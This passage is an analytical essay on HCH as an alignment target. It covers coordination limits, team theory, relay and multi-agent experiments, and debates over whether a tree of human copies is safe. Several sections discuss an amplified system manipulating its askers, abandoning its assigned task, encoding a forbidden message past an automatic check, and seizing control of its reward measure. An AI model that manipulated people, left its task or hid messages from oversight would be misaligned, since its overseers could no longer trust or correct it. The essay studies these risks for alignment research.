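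Dai didn't dispute this. He replied that detailed, laborious work isn't necessarily a problem for a tree with unlimited labour, whereas conflicting interests might do a different kind of damage. He was sceptical of HCH himself, but he wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited labour wouldn't be enough.

Coordination among copies is hard partly because adding more of them doesn't give any copy more than an hour. Even with a billion helpers, the root can read only a few pages. More helpers can condense those pages, but someone has to decide what to leave out, and the right choice may depend on something only the root knows. One participant suggested spending 90% or even 99% of the tree's work on coordination and checking. Wentworth answered that designing such a system would be about as hard as the alignment problem the tree was supposed to solve.

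#### Shah's list

Rohin Shah, who was also more hopeful than Wentworth, listed several differences between a tree and a firm:

- Typical bureaucrats don't seem to share their organisation's goals.
- Designers can work out a detailed way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a firm has to train each employee.
- A tree can have 2¹⁰⁰ copies, which may allow strategies that no human organisation could use.
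- Outsiders impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore.

Wentworth accepted the point about training. He thought that if so much depended on training, HCH proposals should say more about it and people should already be testing it. He was not persuaded that the size of the tree would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size helps only if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one.

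Some of Shah's optimism is about an AI with roughly human competence that simply pursues its task, without a person's other wants, rather than about exact HCH. Exact copies of H would have those wants, although Shah expected even them to have less politics than a group of different people.

By the end, the two were closer than their opening positions suggest, though neither had much evidence about how a billion copies would do. Shah thought a coalition of Shahs would do far better than one, provided they had time to learn and improve how they worked together. Wentworth thought a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he does alone. He expected a larger group to do basically fine, but mainly because it wouldn't end up using very many of its members.

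One programmer in the discussion guessed, based on projects with up to 100 people, that the value a team produces grows with the square root of its size. At that rate, 1.1 billion copies would produce about 33,000 times as much as one person. That would be a very good result with free labour, but a handful of programming projects is too little evidence to support it.

### Organisations without conflicting interests

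Economists have studied organisations whose members all want the same thing. Jacob Marschak introduced the theory of teams partly to account for the cost of information, and Marschak and Radner (1958) developed it further in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information, which describes an HCH tree well. *Incentives in Teams* recommends the team model for large organisations, including centrally planned economies, and HCH resembles a planned economy whose officials have no private aims.

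A small example shows how a team can lose something even when nobody is selfish. Suppose a copy has to choose the size of a fan. The best size differs from the standard one by u + v, where u depends on the number of pupils and v on the length of the ducts. These are independent, each with an average of zero and a variance of one. The copy choosing the fan knows only u, and another copy knows v. The loss is the square of the error:

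L = (x − u − v)²,

where x is the adjustment that the first copy makes.

| What the second copy tells the first | Best choice of x | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | u | 1 |
| Only whether v is positive or negative | u + 0.8 or u − 0.8 | 0.36 |
| The exact value of v | u + v | 0 |

The middle row assumes that v follows a bell curve. The first copy can't reduce these losses by caring more about the pupils. A single yes-or-no message removes almost two thirds of the loss. This is encouraging for a tree with short messages, but someone has to know that duct length matters and ask about it.

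Other tasks lose nothing when divided. If one copy chose an adjustment x, the other chose y, and only the total x + y had to match u + v, each could use its own number. In team theory, the loss from dividing a task therefore depends on who knows what and on how their decisions interact. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, study a more realistic version with many production processes. They compare teams with different patterns of communication, including one in which a central manager allocates resources using full information while each process manager makes local decisions using only local information.

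This literature counts against Dai's claim that economic explanations of waste all depend on conflicting interests. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2013) separates organisations' incentive problems from coordination problems that remain even when everyone shares a purpose. *Why Organizations Fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2016) similarly distinguishes people who don't want to act in the organisation's interests from people who lack the information to do so.

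Wentworth also seems to have missed some of this work. He thought economic theory had a gap because it explained prices using agents with different goals, even though prices would be useful to people with the same goals. Radner describes team theory as a natural framework for studying decentralised arrangements, including market-like ones.

However, showing that an obstacle exists doesn't show that it is large. Team theory usually works out the best possible rules for a given pattern of information. Real copies would probably do worse, since nobody would have calculated the best rules for an unfamiliar problem, but they can ask each other new questions when they realise something is missing. The theory supports Wentworth's view that shared goals aren't enough, but leaves open how much of the waste in actual firms comes from each source.

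*Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire 2024), an account of failing firms, gives more support to Dai. McEntire asks why organisations full of intelligent people come to believe things that many of their members know are false. He starts with Crawford and Sobel's game theory result that a sender can reveal everything when the sender and receiver want the same thing. As their interests diverge, messages become vaguer, until they carry no information and the receiver sensibly ignores them.

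McEntire's cases mostly fit that pattern. Managers at Nokia sent optimistic reports about a failing operating system because they were afraid of their superiors. Wells Fargo employees opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission because they could lose their jobs for missing sales targets. Copies of H have no promotions or quotas, so neither case is much evidence about HCH.

McEntire also thinks false beliefs spread because simple, satisfying stories are easier to remember, and because people copy those with high status and conform to what others seem to believe. Simple stories are attractive, and take effort to check, even when nobody's interests conflict. "Slow the fans" is simpler than a report about airflow, noise and the number of pupils. But McEntire defines the pressure in the title as selection for ideas that help the individual and harm the organisation. Under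 that definition, well-meaning copies without careers wouldn't face this pressure, even if they still preferred simple stories.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought tested people on a version of this problem from September to November 2018. Programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that require both mathematics and code. A typical easy one asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The relay ended when somebody found the right answer, which the Project Euler website could check automatically. Wentworth later recalled a limit of about five minutes but wasn't sure, and Ought's own account gives ten.

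The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem like these.

The success rate was only 10%, but the 48 hours were spread over 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each. Many of the problems therefore got no more time than a single person might have needed, and players spent much of that time catching up. Ought had no comparison group and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone.

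The results on particular problems are more informative. On one, three players built on each other's work and found the answer. On another, 13 attempts came within one part in a hundred million of the right answer, which still counted as a failure. The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but one line of its code wrongly set the first digit of a number. Players couldn't find the mistake in ten minutes, so it survived to the end. This is another example of the credit problem, here caused by an ordinary error.

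One player described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes just reading it took the whole ten-minute turn. The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a task that didn't require understanding the rest, such as coming up with a fast test of whether a number is prime. Dividing the problem worked well when people in the relay managed it, but they often failed to find a good division in the time they had.

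A participant told Wentworth a bleaker story, in which somebody would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought the experiment confirmed what real companies had already shown. Shah had also expected poor results before anyone played. For one hard problem, Shah predicted that the relay would take over fifty times as long as one person, or about 1,500 turns, and might never finish unless an expert who could solve it directly happened to take part. Shah expected 45-minute problems to be much more manageable, and thought that giving each player 30 minutes would have helped considerably.

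The relay was a chain instead of a tree, so each player inherited everything earlier players had written. The players were also different people with little practice at working this way. In 2019, Ought moved on to software for tree-shaped tasks, in which people saw only their own sub-task. The relay is decent evidence that short turns hurt performance and that bad notes make the problem much worse, but weak evidence about trained copies with an hour each. It can't show how a billion of them would do.

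### Teams of language models

Language models make it possible to test much larger teams. Copies of one model have no careers to protect, so testing teams of them can help show whether coordination stays difficult when there are few conflicts of interest.

An early test by the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions. When it worked through an expression in steps, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it answered directly, it was right only 15%, 4% and 2% of the time. Working in steps helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell faster than it would have if each level had a 66% chance of success, which would give 44% at two levels and 29% at three. Deeper expressions probably also contained more calculations, all of which had to be right.

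*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in records of language-model teams at work, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Agents withheld information that another agent needed, ignored what others had told them, or acted on unclear instructions without asking what they meant. This is what Wentworth would expect from colleagues who share a goal. But the models also made plenty of individual mistakes, and a careful person would be more likely to ask about an unclear instruction.

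Whether more agents help depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could investigate different things at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The planning result fits Wentworth's doubts well, though his critics can cite the financial one. However, a fixed budget handicaps teams more than HCH would, because messages between agents take up computation that a single agent could use on the task.

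The strongest evidence against the view that errors simply compound comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each agent chose a single move. For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes, and it discarded replies that looked confused.

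Suppose an agent is right 99.9% of the time and its only alternative is one wrong move. Without voting, it has essentially no chance of making a million moves correctly. If an answer has to lead by k votes, the chance that the wrong one wins is

1 / (1 + (0.999/0.001)ᵏ).

With k = 3, this is about one in a billion, so the whole puzzle fails only about once in a thousand attempts. In Williamson's terms, voting brings a so close to one that almost nothing is lost even over a million steps. As with voting inside a tree, this works only if the errors are independent.

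MAKER therefore addresses small slips in long tasks, which weren't Wentworth's main concern. He had already complained about experimenters choosing tasks that were easy to divide and fixing the division in advance. The researchers gave MAKER's agents a strategy and a description of the discs, so no agent had to decide what the sub-problems were or why they mattered. In the school example, a thousand copies could vote unanimously for a fan speed of 63% without knowing why the speed mattered.

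Mathematics is a harder test, because nobody knows in advance how to split up an unsolved problem. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system by Huang and Yang that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It ran many attempts in parallel. In each attempt, one model criticised the current proof and another revised it, for around 20 rounds. Unlike the relay players, both models could read the whole proof at every round, so the result is better evidence about repeated checking than about dividing a problem into parts.

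On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, that was about a hundred years of agent time. So a very large group of agents has done difficult intellectual work at least once, but this doesn't settle Wentworth's narrower claim about groups whose members may each do only a small piece. If thousands of agents tried separate approaches and a few did most of the successful work, the project was less like HCH than like the story of the relay player who ignored the notes.

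These teams also have advantages that an HCH node lacks. Agents can work for longer than an hour, share files and read each other's drafts, so they have more chances to notice a misunderstanding. A computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof, and this kind of checker can identify the exact step that fails, which makes it much easier to assign credit. The school's question has no such checker, so nobody could confirm the tree's advice until the fans had been running slowly for a few days, and even then the head teacher might blame the stuffy rooms on the weather.

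## Is exact HCH a safe thing to aim at?

In the ventilation example, the tree gave the school harmful advice even though its copies meant well. Some researchers would still call that tree safe, because no copy was working against the pupils. Others require more of a target than good intentions. Whether HCH is worth aiming at depends on what "safe" means and on how much one person's good character guarantees about a tree of a billion copies.

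### The argument by induction

The argument for safety works like a proof by induction, which extends a fact about the smallest case to every larger one. As before, HCHₙ is a tree with n levels of copies below the root.

1. HCH₀ is benign, because it is a careful, well-meaning person working alone.
2. If HCHₙ₋₁ is benign, then HCHₙ is benign too, because its root is a benign person whose helpers are all benign.
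3. Therefore HCHₙ is benign for every n.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Whether the premises hold depends heavily on what "benign" means. If it means "well-intentioned", every node qualifies just by being H, and the induction adds nothing. The school's tree was benign in this sense. If it means "always correct", the conclusion would be very useful, but nobody is right about everything, so even HCH₀ isn't benign. The argument needs a meaning in between, such as "never gives an answer that would do serious harm if the asker relied on it".

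Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, raised a similar problem with Christiano about a chain of AI systems in which each one checks that its more powerful successor is still aligned. Armstrong pointed out that a system might be nice only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain policies. Christiano confirmed that by "aligned" he meant more than nice. In his sense, an aligned system takes no unaligned actions and also judges stronger systems in a way that preserves alignment, including the ability to judge still stronger systems in the same way.

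Armstrong accepted that this property would carry over from one system to the next, but found it much less obvious that people could give it to the first system. He expected that most candidate properties would not carry over, would be too narrow to make a system friendly, or would already contain a full account of human values, which would make the induction pointless. Someone replied that the early systems could defer to people while learning, and that this deference might carry over many times before anyone had such an account.

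HCH avoids part of Armstrong's problem, because the root is the same person as the copies below it and never has to judge a greater mind. But the root is much more powerful than H alone. Someone who has never deceived a colleague may never have been able to predict what a deception would achieve, and a root with a billion helpers might predict it quite well.

Flaws that start out harmless can also grow. One reader of Armstrong's argument imagined an AI whose only fault is that each improved version uses ten times as much energy as the last. If the original uses one watt, nobody checking the early versions would have a reason to object, but the tenth improvement uses ten gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

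Another reader pointed out that small risks compound, much as losses do in Williamson's model. If each step has a 99.9% chance of preserving the property, a thousand steps preserve it only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but the same person fills every level of an HCH tree, so the steps would tend to succeed or fail together. Careful tests of H would therefore provide some evidence about every level, though less about the highest ones, because no tester can give H helpers as capable as a fifty-level tree.

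### The assumptions behind the premises

Each route to failure breaks a particular assumption of the induction.

| Route to failure | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Messages that spread because H repeats them | If helpers mostly give sound answers, the answers that H passes on are sound too |
| Adversarial questions | H keeps acting in good faith whatever H reads |
| Searches and programs that nobody understands | Everything that shapes an answer comes from H |
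| Very long deliberation | H judges inherited conclusions as well as fresh evidence |
| Lost purposes | Good answers to the sub-questions add up to a good answer to the question |

Adversarial questions and dangerous searches could undermine even the claim about HCH₀. Adversarial questions matter here because the claim has to cover every question a node might receive, including strange ones that only a deep tree would produce. Dangerous searches matter because a lone person with a computer can start one. The other three routes break only the step from one level to the next.

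Bias can also break that step. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that biases in people who check the work of more capable AI models can lead to systematic errors. In HCH, the checker shares every bias of the copies whose work it checks.

Protecting one assumption can weaken another. Tight limits on reading help H stay in good faith, but they also remove context H needs to notice when the purpose has been lost. Yudkowsky makes a more general version of this complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He found that Christiano could answer individual objections, but the answers seemed to make other difficulties worse, and Yudkowsky couldn't see any single concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked. This is a serious complaint against the induction because its premises must all hold for the same H following the same rules, so having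 one safe version of HCH and another capable one would not be enough.

Christiano had told Yudkowsky that he hoped to build a system with no pressure towards misalignment. One critic called this self-delusion, because even ordinary people who work for someone else are under pressure to serve themselves. Christiano replied that removing the pressure was his goal and that he hadn't claimed to have achieved it. Designers would therefore have to make alignment carry over from one level to the next, because H's good character does not ensure it.

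### Four meanings of "safe"

People who call HCH safe may mean any of the following:

- The tree shares H's values.
- It does the task that the asker set.
- It doesn't manipulate the asker.
- Its answers are good for the world.

Being aligned with H and succeeding at the task usually go together, but a reader of Udell's paper on adversarial questions invented a case in which they don't. Somebody asks HCH for the capital of France. H knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. The reader thinks that H would clearly reply "42" and that a tree working as intended would too. The tree would then fail at its task because it was aligned with H.

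The table adds two variations on the reader's case. In one, only a believable lie will save the world. In the other, H is mistaken about what "42" will do.

| What H believes, and what the tree replies | Shares H's values | Does the task | Avoids manipulation | Good for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H knows "42" will save the world; "42" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| H knows "42" will save the world; "Paris" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
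| H knows only the lie "Lyon" will save the world; "Lyon" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| H wrongly thinks "42" will save the world; "42" | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The "Lyon" row assumes that H would tell a lie to save the world. A stricter H would never lie, so a tree built from that person would be easier to trust but would let the world end. The last row is probably the most worrying in practice. An H several levels down who has read a frightening but mistaken argument would act exactly as a heroic H would, and the asker couldn't tell the two apart.

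In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said that an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. This definition does not settle the France case, because the person who asked about France wants to know the capital but presumably cares much more about the world surviving.

### Why a faithful tree might not answer

The example is contrived, but the same conflict arises in ordinary use whenever an altruistic H can think of a more important question than the one asked. The reader who proposed the France example expects an aligned tree to answer the more important question. The tree might fit both answers into one reply, but the original question could easily rank below 100,000 others in importance.

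The asker could instead request whatever information would be most useful, but then the tree chooses both the question and the answer. The reader remarked that if there is a tool in this situation, it is the people asking.

H might also think misleading the asker is justified. Udell had argued that if H wouldn't deliberately manipulate people, a tree of copies of H wouldn't either. The reader compared this to saying that someone who wouldn't do a certain thing still wouldn't do it with a trillion dollars. H's values may survive such a change, but H's plans depend on resources, and a copy of H in a huge tree has vastly more of them than H ever had. If H concluded that the people asking were about to do something monstrous and that there was no time to persuade them honestly, H might manipulate them to prevent the harm, even with no wish to manipulate them for its own sake.

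This also makes a faulty tree harder to detect. If an aligned tree would sometimes manipulate people for their own good, a proven case of manipulation could come from either a working tree or a broken one. It would show that something had gone wrong only if an aligned tree would never manipulate anyone.

Hubinger suggests checking that a model trained to imitate HCH is myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and not by the output's consequences. This check could rule out a model that schemes, but it wouldn't change what H does. If H would reply "42" because of the consequences, a perfectly myopic imitator would still reply "42", since it copies H's answer.

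### Is a modest research assistant enough?

Udell answered that HCH only has to help researchers design the second system in his plan. For that, it could be a meek assistant that works on whatever they ask, even when they ask the wrong questions. He admitted that a meek system has some failure modes that a wiser, more independent one would lack, but thought people could use it to help build the wiser kind.

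The reader had no objection to a meek assistant but saw no reason to expect one from HCH. The usual argument is that the system is aligned because it imitates the person. A tree that always sticks to its task would have to stop imitating the person whenever the person would do something else. Designers who want such a tree need another argument that it is safe in those cases, and the reader hadn't seen one.

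Suppose the designers add an automatic check that blocks any reply that strays from the task. An H who needs to get "42" to the outside world can still encode it in a reply the check allows, perhaps by listing exactly 42 facts about Paris. H would try this less often because the check makes it less likely to work, but H would still want to get the number out. The reader found this more worrying the more capable the tree becomes, and compared it to keeping a powerful AI in a box.

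Udell's plan looks better if H sincerely values being a reliable assistant. People often take on such roles. For example, a court interpreter faithfully translates testimony they believe is false because they think trials work better that way. An H with the same attitude would probably answer questions about bees and classroom fans as asked. But H might well abandon the role if the stakes seemed high enough, just as an interpreter might mistranslate a sentence they were sure would start a war.

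Udell's assistant would face high stakes quite soon, because its purpose is to help build a much more powerful AI. The reader thought that a tree could go very quickly from having no reason to abandon its task to having an obvious one, just as it became capable enough to be useful. It would not help much if the more powerful AI took two years to build instead of two minutes, because an H who could foresee that AI's effects would already be deciding whether to help bring them about.

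### Whose values does H represent?

A perfect copy of you seems, by definition, to be aligned with you, at least when it starts. But most people who ask HCH a question would not be H, and most people affected by the answer would never have met H. Udell hoped that choosing the person carefully would let us be sure that the tree shared our goals. A reader replied that we could at best be fairly confident that it would share that person's values, and that those values will differ from ours in some respects.

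Suppose the county asks whether to approve the pesticide, and H is a biologist who cares a lot about insects. A tree that works perfectly might advise a ban. If H were instead a farmer with a large loan, the tree might advise approval on the same evidence. Neither tree would be mistaken by its own H's values, so giving the copies more time or better helpers would not resolve the disagreement.

H could avoid taking sides by giving a conditional answer, such as "Approve it if you think the farmers' extra income is worth the loss of a tenth of the hives." That would be a good habit to write into the rulebook, and it would leave the decision to the county. But H would answer this way only if H thought the county should decide, and an H who regarded the pesticide as an atrocity might not think so.

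H could also be a committee of a biologist, a farmer and a beekeeper. Their compromise would represent more people, but someone would still have to choose the members and decide what happens when they disagree.

Armstrong has suggested that whether an AI is aligned with people may depend on its circumstances and how much power it has. The same could be true of people. We often trust a doctor or a judge whose values differ from ours, partly because they have limited power and we can appeal to somebody else. An adviser that has done three million years of work is much harder to overrule, so small differences between H's values and ours would matter more.

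### What supporters and critics have claimed

Christiano called HCH "pretty problematic" in *Humans Consulting HCH*, the post that named it, though he knew of no better precise model of enlightened judgement. HCH gives researchers a definite procedure to imitate, but someone still has to argue that the procedure leads to good decisions.

Other researchers later described HCH as equivalent to one person thinking for a long time. Christiano said he had this in mind if all went well, but that we don't know whether it will. He added that when people talk about someone thinking for ten thousand years, they assume the person stays aligned, and that we can't simply assume this of HCH. In reply to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, he agreed that we need to understand deliberation better before we can be confident in any alignment scheme. He wanted to work out exactly which parts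 of it we need to understand, whereas many of his critics wanted a broad theory of good reasoning.

#### Hubinger's comparison

Hubinger argues for HCH as a target by asking what each training method would produce if it worked perfectly. Perfect imitative amplification would produce HCH, whose parts are people, so we can at least reason about how they would behave together. Perfect training on human approval would produce a tree in which people alternate with models that try to win approval, and he thinks such models could easily exploit human judgement. Perfect training by debate would produce superhuman arguments that nobody can predict.

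By Hubinger's standard, a training objective is aligned if every model that scores perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. Someone asked why he included the word "trying", since a perfect model would surely succeed. He replied that HCH would still make innocent mistakes, and that his argument only makes sense if these don't count against alignment. So the tree that made the classrooms stuffy would count as aligned. This is a reasonable way to separate malice from error, but someone who acts on HCH's answers needs protection from both.

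Hubinger was more guarded in his 2020 overview of safety proposals. He hoped that control over the people in the tree would keep memetic selection from steering its answers, but he accepted that those people might carry out a misaligned policy, accidentally or on purpose. His hope seems too optimistic, because memes can spread through honest copies of H. To prevent that, designers would have to change what H finds worth repeating.

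Even if exact HCH were safe, an approximation of it might not be. According to a participant in an email discussion between Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders, Christiano saw a big problem for imitation once the human-plus-model team becomes too capable for the trained model to copy properly. Getting as close as possible to HCH would then give good results only with a sophisticated notion of "close". For example, "The pesticide is not safe" and "The pesticide is safe" differ by one word. A model that couldn't follow the tree's reasoning might match its vocabulary and tone but still get that word wrong.

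Yudkowsky considers imperfect imitation the more urgent danger. He thinks even a faithful simulation of a person would eventually break under sufficiently complicated use, but he expects HCH schemes to fail long before that because the copies people could build would be imperfect. He thinks those copies would kill us if they were scaled up to do vast amounts of work.

#### Steiner's denial

In 2022 Steiner rejected the claim that amplification solves outer alignment. He argued that amplification, debate and training on human approval all reward claims for being convincing and palatable to people, whether or not they are true. In amplification, the information that moves through the tree depends on what people choose to pass on, and training may strengthen this pattern. He concluded that a method isn't a solution if it works only when humans converge on rational behaviour.

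A critic asked how such a flaw could kill everyone, since any halfway reasonable supervisor would discourage that. Steiner replied that such a supervisor would only discourage getting caught. He added that a flaw need not cause a catastrophe to fail his standard, because he wants the AI to have an incentive to do the best things. The critic thought that if we remain alive and in charge, we can fix the other problems by trial and error, as we usually do.

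The critic's standard is easier to meet and may be the right one for a first system. A shallow HCH tree that gives mediocre ethical advice might meet it, because people could notice the bad advice and stop asking. But trial and error only works if people can recognise a mistake and still have the power to correct it, so a tree that convinced its users that a mistake was an insight would fail even this standard.

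#### From 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a project to align superintelligent AI within four years. Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, planned to rely partly on recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. In the discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, Christiano observed that Leike's argument for safety, unlike the argument for amplification, "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH". Leike's argument depends on whether teams of weaker agents can defend against stronger ones.

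Leike, who wasn't entirely sure what Christiano meant, described the question as whether a smart AI could sneak something malicious, such as harmful code, past a motivated supervisor who has help from a similarly smart AI. This is a narrower problem than proving that a tree of copies gives good advice about everything, but Christiano described one of its difficulties. If people judge an AI's proposed actions before it carries them out, they may reject good plans because the AI may know things about the consequences that they don't, which makes the system less useful. If they let it act and then judge the results, they eventually reward an AI for seizing control of whatever measures those results.

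Christiano also thought it unlikely that amplification or debate would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, though he saw little sign yet of a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. Another participant had looked for positive arguments that HCH is good and found few. Human reasoning seemed to this participant too unreliable to support one, as in decision theory, where most professionals apparently endorse a theory the participant considers wrong. The participant asked Christiano what fact a future historian would cite to explain why HCH was a good target despite the unreliability of human reasoning.

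A version of the dispute reappeared in 2025 in work on debate by the UK AI Security Institute. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* represents the human as a function H : X → ΔY, which takes a question from X and returns a probability distribution over the answers Y. A larger computation M consults this human many times, for simplicity only at the ends of its branches. The approach depends on M(H) being safe. Whether it is safe is almost the same question as whether HCH is safe, although HCH puts people at every node.

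As with voting inside a tree, asking many times removes random errors but not biases. If H picks the right answer out of two 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time. If a bias lowers H's rate to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

A researcher on the project proposed looking for methods that report uncertainty when questions are too unlike those people usually get right. He compared this to Newton's physics, which is wrong in extreme conditions but still useful to anyone who knows roughly where it fails. A sceptic replied that we can't draw the same boundary for philosophy, where people often accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. The researcher was more hopeful about getting by with imperfect methods, provided competition doesn't force people to rely on AI for questions outside the boundary.

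Another critic of the debate work wondered whether a reasonable judge would lead to good behaviour in an infinite structure or "something crazy" would happen, and whether an approximation might do better. An approximation of HCH might, because a meme that usually takes over a deep tree may rarely reach the root of a shallow one. If so, the shallow tree is the better target, even though it is further from unlimited HCH.

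In November 2025, Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of the AI risks that he has tried to make clear to other people. He says there that Christiano acknowledged some of his objections to amplification and proposed solutions, but Dai still doubts that the solutions work.

### Would researchers go astray anyway?

One reader of Steiner's work on attractors defended HCH differently, arguing that a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of us should find any solution to the alignment problem that we could plausibly find ourselves. If the imitation instead ended up with a bad answer or in a strange attractor, our own research would have ended up there too. HCH would therefore be no worse than carrying on without it.

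This doesn't show that HCH is safe, because human research could fail too. It also covers only the failures that the copies share with ordinary researchers. No group of people could try 10³⁰ arguments on one another or run a billion programs each, so people are much less likely than HCH to find a perfectly persuasive message or a scheming program.

Steiner accepted that we can also see a person's passage through time as a process with attractors. But he thought HCH might do worse, partly because the copies are identical and can pass each other so little information. Each copy also has to produce an answer, whereas a person isn't expected to have one ready for the next day.

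Steiner expects the copies' shared psychology to make attractors larger, longer-lasting and weirder. If H approaches a philosophical problem in an unproductive way, every new copy starts with the same approach, which tends to shape how it interprets the other copies' answers. H could ask copies to search for arguments that might change H's mind, but Steiner thinks they would mostly find attractors. He considers HCH highly subject to "philosophical luck".

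The defender of imitation suggested copying several people, perhaps all researchers who work on AI risk. This would bring back much of the disagreement that ordinary research depends on. The defender added that the simulation shouldn't include the whole world, because a simulated world might build its own malign AI, which could then influence the answers.

Similarly, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing alignment research may make more correlated mistakes than people do, because the systems share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods. Even correct results could then be combined into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. Exact copies of one person would have this problem in an extreme form. If one mistake in twenty falls into a blind spot common to all the copies, adding checkers cannot bring the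 proportion of missed mistakes below 5%.

The defender had a good response to the demand for an answer. The root can ask for the most useful thoughts about alignment that H could have in a million rounds of work. Each copy works for its two weeks, writes down what it has learned, and asks the next copy to continue with one fewer round left. No copy has to reach a conclusion early, and the chain does about 38,000 years of thinking.

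This makes HCH much more like ordinary research, but it depends heavily on the notes. Two weeks might be too short for a new copy even to learn the earlier results. The defender suggested longer rounds and thought the only drawback would be the time spent catching up, including rebuilding intuitions that nobody had managed to write down. That may be true of a mathematical proof, which a newcomer can check line by line, but it is less likely to be true of a doubt that nobody wrote down.

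Ordinary researchers also publish as they go, so if they spend ten years on a mistaken idea, other people can object. The chain would do its 38,000 years of work before anyone outside read any of it, and the only people who could object then would be those who had asked for help because they couldn't solve the problem themselves.
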